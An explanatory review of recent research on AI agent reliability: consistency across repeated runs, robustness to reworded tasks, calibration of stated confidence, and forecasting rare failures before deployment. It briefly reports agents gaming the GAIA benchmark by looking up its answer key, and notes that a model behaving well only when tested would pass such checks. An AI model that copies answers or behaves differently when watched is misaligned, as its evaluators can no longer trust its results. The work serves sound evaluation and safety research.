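The choice of word matters because Hägele and colleagues draw conclusions about future AI, suggesting that failures of advanced systems may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Part of their argument is that language models are not naturally optimisers, and that optimisers of a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. The objection in the critical blog post is that systems that produce grammatical English are also a tiny fraction,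 yet language models produce it because developers train them to.

A better argument in the paper is that variation accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. This would explain why longer runs are less consistent, though the researchers did not test the mechanism. The reply in the comments also acknowledged that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for systems far more capable than people.

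An agent can make systematic errors even when its goal is right. The smallest optimisers missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path to it. Similarly, a loan agent that always miscalculates a debt ratio makes a systematic error, even if its goal is what the lender wants.

Hägele and colleagues also distinguish between a model that consistently misses its training objective and one whose training objective differs from what its developers intended. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful errors of the second kind, so the experiments cannot show how often agents consistently pursue badly chosen objectives. They nevertheless conclude that this problem deserves relatively more attention. A model that behaved well whenever it was tested and badly afterwards would show no systematic error in such experiments.

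The variable part of the error can also have several causes. Suppose a loan agent sometimes rejects a seasonal worker it should approve. It might have read about the seasonal income early in the run and lost track of it, never asked for the tax return that would have shown that income, or had all the facts and weighed them badly.

A lender could investigate by repeating the missing fact just before the decision. If that fixed the problem, the agent had probably lost track of the fact. The lender could also give the agent an explicit way to request more documents. If that fixed the problem, the agent had probably failed to look for the fact. The lender could not tell which repair to try from error-incoherence alone.

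The researchers acknowledge that the need for a target also limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals. For a loan agent, the lender would have to choose the correct decision for each test file. An agent that writes varied marketing messages would have no single correct answer, and its user might want the variation.

### Why averaging helps answers more than actions

If an agent's errors are mostly variance, averaging several answers should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original value, as theory predicts, but did not change the systematic error.

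For the agent with p = 0.75 in the earlier table, averaging three scores would reduce the variance from 0.1875 to 0.0625 and the total error from 0.25 to 0.125. No amount of averaging would bring the total below 0.0625, the squared systematic error.

A majority vote works differently, because it selects the most common answer and discards the rest. It can therefore make systematic error better or worse. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, show that the result depends on a margin:

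margin = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. Adding independent votes makes the correct answer more likely to win if the margin is positive, and the most popular wrong answer more likely to win if it is negative.

If the model that was right 40% of the time on a four-option question spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three options, κ is one third and the margin is +0.2, so a large enough vote will nearly always be right. If all its wrong answers fall on one option, κ is 1 and the margin is −0.2, so a large vote will nearly always be wrong.

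Shen and Yao took 20 answers per question from several models and looked at the questions where the majority vote was wrong. The wrong answers were more concentrated than if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On many questions, all the wrong answers were the same option. Larger models and those designed for reasoning had more concentrated wrong answers.

This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models tend to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, but both could be true. Some hard questions may produce scattered errors, and others a shared mistake that more votes would reinforce. Shen and Yao's sample was less likely to include questions with widely scattered errors, because they examined only questions where the vote failed, and a wrong answer can't win a vote unless a good number of the samples choose it.

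Asking a model to think again does not reliably stop it from repeating a mistake. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then for one with full reasoning. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, 42% of the immediate answers were wrong, and the model repeated the same wrong answer after reasoning in about 62% of those cases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it repeated only 26% of its wrong immediate answers.

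Other models may help more because they do not necessarily make the same mistakes. Shen and Yao asked three other models whenever a Qwen3 model's intermediate and final answers disagreed, without showing them either answer. This was more accurate than the Qwen3 model's own reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons. Some of the gain may come from using stronger models, since the Qwen3 models had 4 or 8 billion parameters and one of the others had 70 billion.

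All these methods are easier to use on answers than on actions. Averaging several attempts requires starting each one from the same state, and Hägele and colleagues point out that agents acting in the world usually cannot return to an earlier state. A lender could run the agent on an application five times, using a frozen copy of the data, and combine the decisions before sending a letter. But if the agent has to email the applicant for more information, five runs would mean five emails, and the applicant might answer each one differently.

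Even when a reset is possible, the actions may have no sensible average. If one run asks for a payslip and another for a tax return, the lender cannot send a request halfway between them. Voting on each action would avoid this problem, but the agent would have to choose an action several times at every step, and most of those choices could still share the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction, such as checking work and backtracking, to reduce variance too, but an agent can backtrack only if its earlier actions are reversible.

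## Repeating the same task and changing its irrelevant details

The simplest test of a loan agent is to give it the same file several times and see whether the decision changes. A tester can then alter something that should not matter, such as the wording of the instructions, and run the file again. Research groups at Princeton University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published large tests of this kind in 2026.

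### Why identical inputs give different runs

Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should in theory give identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used temperature zero for every model that allowed it, but agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

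One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs an enormous number of additions to score the possible next tokens, and their order can differ between requests. For example, it can depend on how many users' requests the server processes together in a batch, which varies with how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can determine which of two almost equally probable tokens scores higher.

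*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much variation remains at temperature zero. The researchers tested three open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2, on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, zero and the model's recommended setting, which made 12 setups. They ran each setup ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

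Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. In all six pairs of setups, their standard deviation was at least as high at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature zero makes scores less steady, but a lender can't rely on it for repeatable decisions. It can also make an agent solve fewer tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature in one scaffold and 20.4% at temperature zero, though Devstral 2 did about equally well at both.

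One task shows how a small difference can grow over a run. Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, eventually put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

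Runs usually diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues argue that such differences cascade into different strategies, and the Django example shows how this can happen. However, a different word does not always change the result. Temperature zero delayed the first difference about tenfold here but did not make the scores steadier, so knowing where two runs diverge may not help predict how often their outcomes will differ. A more direct test would be to change one early token, let the agent continue, and count how often the outcome changes.

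Temperature also does not affect changes in the agent's environment, such as an updated web page. Once an agent has taken a different path, it will make different queries.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the chance that an agent solves a task on a single attempt. Two other measures describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt:

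pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

At 80% success per run, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can try five times and keep whichever attempt works, while pass^5 is relevant to a company whose agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly for five customers in a row.

Testers do not know p and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent solved a task in c of m runs. The standard method calculates what would happen if someone picked k of those m runs at random:

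pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 comes to 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method overestimates pass^5 on average, because the fifth power magnifies overestimates of the success rate more than underestimates.

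For a whole benchmark, testers average the results over all tasks. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. So in a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of tasks every time, never solved 47.1%, and had mixed results on the other 37.4%. If the agent had been equally likely to solve every task, with a 34.4% chance each time, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. Much of its success and failure was therefore repeatable, but on more than a third of the tasks a single run would not have shown what the agent usually did.

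Devstral 2 was more consistent in the simpler scaffold. It solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 49.1% on all five attempts. On about 27% of tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

### A score for outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues summarise repeated runs with a measure called outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. They average the scores over all tasks.

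Suppose two agents each solve 80% of tasks on average. The first always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 8 of 10 tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Solves each task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |

A lender could use the first agent safely by sending the two kinds of file it gets wrong to a person. This would not work with the second agent, because it might get any file wrong.

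Outcome consistency equals twice the rate of agreement between repeat runs (described earlier), minus 1, so Agent C's 58% agreement on X applicants corresponds to a score of 0.16. It can also be calculated for approvals and rejections when nobody knows the right answer, if p stands for the share of runs that approve.

The score is too generous when there are few runs. Imagine an agent that decides by tossing a fair coin, so that its true consistency is 0. In five runs, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same result every time, which scores 1. It has a 5 in 16 chance of a four-to-one split, which scores 0.36, and a 10 in 16 chance of a three-to-two split, which scores 0.04. The average is 0.2. In general, K runs give an average score of

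true consistency + (1 − true consistency) / K

A coin-tossing agent would therefore score 0.33 on average with three runs and 0.05 with 20. Testers can correct for this, but they should not compare uncorrected scores from tests with different numbers of runs.

An earlier preprint of the Princeton paper contained a more serious mistake. According to the researchers' website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave a score of 0 to every task on which some runs succeeded and others failed, so an agent that succeeded on four runs out of five looked as inconsistent as one that succeeded on three. The version published at the ICML 2026 conference uses the corrected formula, and all the Princeton figures below come from that version or the updated website.

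### Newer agents are more accurate but not much steadier

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two sets of tasks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

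The researchers also had to stop agents from looking up the answers to GAIA. In earlier tests, the agent's folder contained a file with the correct answer, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answer key. Copying answers can make an agent look both accurate and consistent, so the final version blocked access to the file and the websites.

The table shows three of the models, with GAIA scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The last column gives the lowest outcome consistency mathematically possible at each model's accuracy, which is the score an agent would get if it were equally likely to succeed on every question.

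| Model | GAIA accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but was hardly any more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was more consistent than either because it nearly always failed. Its consistency score of 0.84 equals those of the best models on GAIA, but those models answered about 70% to 80% of questions correctly.

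The last column shows that outcome consistency isn't quite independent of accuracy, although the paper describes its measures that way. An agent that is nearly always wrong or nearly always right must score highly. This affects one of the paper's main findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That is plausible, but smaller models could also score highly because they fail steadily.

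Accuracy does not explain all the differences in consistency, however. Six of the 15 models answered between 25% and 35% of GAIA questions correctly, but their outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.82.

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 again improved more in accuracy than in consistency. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, compared with 60.3% and 0.80 in its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 20.5% and 0.76 in its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These numbers fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (three on each of the 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five on each) gives that percentage. With three runs, the consistency scores mean that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on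 seven. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

The paper's broadest claim is that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. Its overall reliability score averages scores for consistency, robustness to irrelevant changes and the quality of the agent's stated confidence. Averaged over both benchmarks, the models' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

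These ranges are hard to compare because the scales differ. Even the least accurate model scored 0.72 for consistency and 0.92 for robustness, which left later models little room to improve. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA is better evidence, because both models could have scored much higher or lower for consistency.

### The same actions in a different order

An agent is harder to audit if its actions vary between runs of the same task, even when the outcomes are the same. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer sequence.

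Suppose a loan agent requests the credit record, then the bank statements, then confirmation from the employer. On the next run, it requests the employer's confirmation first, then the credit record, then the bank statements. The two runs contain the same actions, so the first score is a perfect 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes one deletion and one insertion, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

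On GAIA, the 15 models averaged about 0.83 for the mix of actions and 0.67 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary in when they take them, and that improving reliability will require steadier planning. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper defines the scores so that the one for order can never be higher than the one for the mix. Any difference in the mix also requires edits to the sequence, so only the size of the gap is informative.

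The amount of work also varied between runs. The paper's measure of resource consistency falls as time, cost and similar quantities vary more. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a typical variation of about half the average. A lender paying for each model call would struggle to predict the cost of processing a single application, even if every run reached the same decision.

### Broken tools, new formats and different wording

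Rabanser and colleagues then changed details that a competent agent should be able to handle. They made three kinds of change:

- **Faults.** One in five tool calls ran into a simulated problem, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Formats.** Tools returned the same information in a different form. For instance, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
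- **Wording.** OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals.

The score for each test is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, with a maximum of 1. On GAIA, the average was about 0.97 for faults, 0.98 for formats and 0.82 for wording, so the average model lost almost a fifth of its accuracy when the question was reworded. Scores for wording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.2 was one exception to the high scores for faults, at only 0.62.

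The agents coped better with technical failures than with a change of wording, which the researchers call counterintuitive, but the test of faults was fairly mild. In the paper's pseudocode, software automatically retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would receive a fault on about 2% of its calls. An agent that made 20 calls per run would encounter no faults in about 65% of its runs, whereas the change of wording affected every run. The experiment therefore shows that these agents coped with occasional faults, but not that faults are generally less of a problem than changes of wording.

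Some of the rewriting may also have changed what the tasks meant. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who wants to check three bags becomes a customer with "three total", and an airline might charge the two different fees. The main results used a different style of rewriting from this example, but the same model wrote both. People would have to check the rewritten tasks before a tester could attribute the whole loss of accuracy to the agents.

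Wording probably still has a real effect. On τ-bench, where the agent chooses from a small set of airline tools, the average score for wording was higher, about 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does less damage there because the possible actions are limited. On GAIA, a misreading might send an agent to different websites. A loan agent with a fixed list of checks is closer to τ-bench, while one that researches applicants online is closer to GAIA.

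Scores based on total accuracy can hide some sensitivity to irrelevant changes. If, after a change of wording, an agent fails ten tasks it used to solve and solves ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and it scores a perfect 1. To detect this, a tester needs to compare results task by task and run the original wording several times, since some results would change even without the rewording.

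Another weakness is that a high robustness score means little for an agent that solves few tasks to begin with. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 for robustness to both faults and changes in wording, but its initial success rate was only about a fifth.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Variation between runs also makes it difficult to tell which of two agents is better. Many published comparisons are based on one run of each agent per task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Devstral 2, for example, scored from 60.6% to 66.6% in one setup at temperature zero. A developer who ran it once before and once after a change might see an improvement of several points even if the change had no effect.

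The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the standard deviation of the score, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs for each agent is about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Each run here means one attempt at every task in the benchmark. At the median standard deviation in the study, 1.5 points, the requirements are as follows:

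| Difference to detect | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. A small improvement therefore takes many runs to confirm, while a large one may be obvious after a single run.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points in the average score over 500 tasks can hide large variation on individual tasks, because much of that variation cancels out in the average. If the tasks vary independently, multiplying the variance of the score by 500 gives the average of p(1 − p), which is about 0.11 and corresponds to an outcome consistency of roughly 0.55. The coin-tossing loan agent described earlier also had a steady total but unpredictable individual results.

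The same formula gives a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, instead of 1.5, for a small benchmark of 26 tasks with similar variability. Five runs of each agent could then reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Many of the differences between models on τ-bench are smaller than this.

More runs cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks. The calculation treats the benchmark as fixed and estimates which agent is better on those 500 tasks, so it gives no information about kinds of task the benchmark leaves out.

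### When variation is useful

A higher consistency score is not always better, because some users want variation, as with the marketing messages mentioned earlier. Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection and reply that the right level of consistency depends on the job, and that users can leave out any measure that conflicts with their goals. They also note that an agent with several ways of solving a problem may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that always follows the same plan.

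A stronger reply to the objection would have been that outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeds, so a brainstorming tool that produces different but useful ideas every time would score 1. The objection applies mainly to the measure of trajectories, which penalizes variety even if every run succeeds. Recording only success or failure also makes outcome consistency too lenient in some cases. If an airline agent refunds the wrong customer on one run and does nothing on the next, both runs are failures, and the measure counts them as consistent.

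Variation between attempts can also help an agent solve harder problems. The largest gain from five attempts in the Stockholm study was 24.9 points, for Devstral 2 in the R2E-Gym scaffold. But this helps only if someone can identify the successful attempt. A programmer may have tests that show which version of the code works, whereas a lender would not know for years which of five loan decisions was right. As with averaging, the attempts must also do no harm before someone chooses between them.

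If a lender's decisions varied between attempts, applicants could also gain by reapplying. An applicant with a 50% chance of approval on each attempt would have a 97% chance of at least one approval in five. Applicants who knew to reapply would get loans more often than equally strong applicants who didn't, and the lender would approve far more borderline cases than it intended.

How much variation is acceptable also depends on whether a person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their inconsistency, since a programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does damage. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest might be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone. This assumes that the person notices the failures, but a loan officer who has seen nine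 sensible recommendations in a row may not look closely at the tenth.

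## Forecasting failures before deployment

A loan officer could review an agent's recommendations more efficiently if they knew which ones were likely to be wrong. That prediction might come from the agent itself, a person familiar with its behavior, another model, or a statistical estimate based on tests. Comparing these sources requires a way to score their predictions.

### Calibration, separation and the Brier score

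An agent can attach a confidence to each decision, which is its estimate of the probability that the decision is right. The agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, decisions it makes with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. To measure calibration, testers group decisions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

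Separation measures how well the confidence distinguishes successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Statisticians call this AUROC, and Rabanser and colleagues call it "discrimination". The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

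The table shows three hypothetical agents that each get 70% of loan files right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every file | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% on half the files (95% of them right), 45% on the rest (45% right) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 99% on files it gets right, 95% on files it gets wrong | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every file the same confidence, so a loan officer can't use that confidence to choose which files to check. The last agent has the worst Brier score, but a lender would catch every mistake by sending each file with a confidence below 97% to a person. A lender can also correct poor calibration by replacing each stated confidence with the agent's success rate on past files with the same confidence. This wouldn't help with the first agent, because every file would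 still have the same confidence.

The Brier score partly measures how often an agent succeeds. An agent that always states its true average success rate, p, scores p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. More accurate agents therefore tend to get lower, and so better, Brier scores even if they are no better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Rabanser and colleagues base the confidence component of their overall reliability score entirely on the Brier score, so some of that component's improvement may reflect higher accuracy.

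Their individual results for calibration and separation are more informative. They asked 15 models to rate their own confidence after each run, and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Separation generally improved on τ-bench, the airline test, but not on GAIA, the test of open-ended research questions, where some of the newest models did worse. The τ-bench result is less certain because it is based on only 26 tasks, compared with GAIA's 165.

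Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, calibration improved because correct solutions were no longer marked as failures due to a wrong answer key.

### Agents overestimate their own chances

A rating given after a run can help a lender decide whether to send the letter, but not whether to give the agent the file. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions made before, during and after 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified. The predictions came from a separate agent built on the same model. This agent could read the code but not run or change it.

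| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after the run | Separation before the run | Separation after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

A forecaster who knew only each model's average success rate would have been much better calibrated. Gemini's predictions before the run averaged 99%, but its success rate was 22%. Predicting 99% every time would give a Brier score of 0.76, compared with 0.17 for predicting 22% every time.

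All three models' estimates of success separated successes from failures slightly better before the run than after it, even though the models had less information beforehand. With 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing agent's estimate. For one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the right name for a browser setting might be hard to find. After seeing the finished code, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the code failed.

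Predictions made during the run were not much better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by 46 points in runs that went on to succeed and 38 points in runs that failed, so a user who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend on SWE-bench Verified, where all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself after every tool call, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer, which might explain the difference. Only four of the ten models Barkan and colleagues tested had significantly better separation at the end of a task than at the start.

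Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could use their predictions to make decisions. They offered each model nine short programming jobs, one at a time, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model could solve half the jobs on average, so it would earn nothing by accepting all or none of them, and 50 cents per job if it predicted perfectly. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which jobs it would solve. An agent that is only modestly good at predicting its failures can therefore still be useful if it is cautious enough about when to act.

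Some models forecast better when asked to criticize the work first. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, the share of failed runs that it rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for successes and failures, so a statistical correction would have worked better. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for failures than for successes, though this could be chance.

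Asking several models whether an attempt will succeed is not a reliable safeguard. Before the runs, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that models are also poor at predicting their own failures outside agent tasks. When asked to write a question that they would probably get wrong, nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer.

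### Predictions by people and by other models

Professional AI evaluators are cautious about what their results predict. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much about behaviour outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

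These are expert opinions that have not been scored as forecasts. In a direct test, loan officers would study an agent's past runs and then predict its decisions on new files. The baseline would be always predicting the agent's most common decision. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment on trivia and drawings in which models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people predicted theirs, or better. That experiment tested self-knowledge, so it does not show how well people can predict an agent.

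Statistical predictions have clearer results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. If m is the ability of the model, s the contribution of the scaffold and d the difficulty of the task, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(m + s − d))

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Ge and colleagues estimated m and s from published results. For tasks that no agent had attempted, they predicted d from the task description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. The table gives the separation they achieved.

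| What they predicted | Simple baseline | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| New pairings of a known model and a known scaffold, same benchmark | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| SWE-bench Pro, with no results from that benchmark | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GSO, a test of making programs faster, with no results from that benchmark | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The predictions always beat the baseline, but they were much weaker for unfamiliar benchmarks. A lender would also have no reference solution for a new loan application. The best separation on new SWE-bench Verified tasks was 0.79 when the predictions used only the task description.

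The baseline in the first row reaches 0.72 even though it ignores the task and uses only each agent's average success rate. The score is high because the data mix strong and weak agents, and most successes come from the strong ones. These figures are therefore not comparable with those from Kaddour and colleagues, who calculated separation for one model at a time.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns of a similar problem when a single score covers tasks of different difficulty and different stages of a run. Suppose half of a lender's files are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. An agent that recognises only the type of file and predicts 90% or 30% accordingly would have a separation of 0.81. It could refer hard files to a person, but it could not tell which easy files it was about to get wrong.

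Other methods predict success from a record of the run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from the software company Salesforce, applied a simple statistical model to features of the whole run and improved on existing methods across eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the numbers inside a model as it chose its actions. In open models with up to 14 billion parameters, these numbers predicted success better than the model's text did. A lender who rents a model over the internet usually cannot see them.

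A forecaster can also predict variation from a single run. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes one that starts as a copy of a reasoning model and is trained to read one record of that model's reasoning. It predicts whether the model would behave consistently if run again, and how it would respond to changes in the input. The forecaster did better than strong models that read the same record without this training. If this worked for loan agents, a lender could flag erratic decisions without rerunning every file.

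### What a clean test leaves open

Separation can be measured only if the test contains some failures, and a serious failure may be too rare to appear in any test a lender can practically run. If an agent fails at rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. 300 runs without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but an agent with a 1% failure rate would still fail about 10,000 times in a million runs.

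Completing n runs without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3/n, so a lender would need about three million such runs to rule out a rate above one in a million. The runs must also be representative of real use, since thirty runs on each of ten files would mostly show how the agent handles those ten files.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that behaves well on every test query may still have come closer to failing on some than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures in a larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

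1. For each test query, measure p, the probability that the model produces the unwanted output.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Out of 999 queries, the highest score represents the top 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of their rarity, then extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

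Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor, which is two thirds in the made-up example below.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the unwanted output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
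| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Many small risks can also add up, even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful output.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests asking Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000.

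The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large ratios are between tiny probabilities, because the researchers measured the chance of one exact wording. The average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was less than two percentage points.

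The method was better at forecasting the share of queries that would exceed a given level of risk. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under many sets of instructions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

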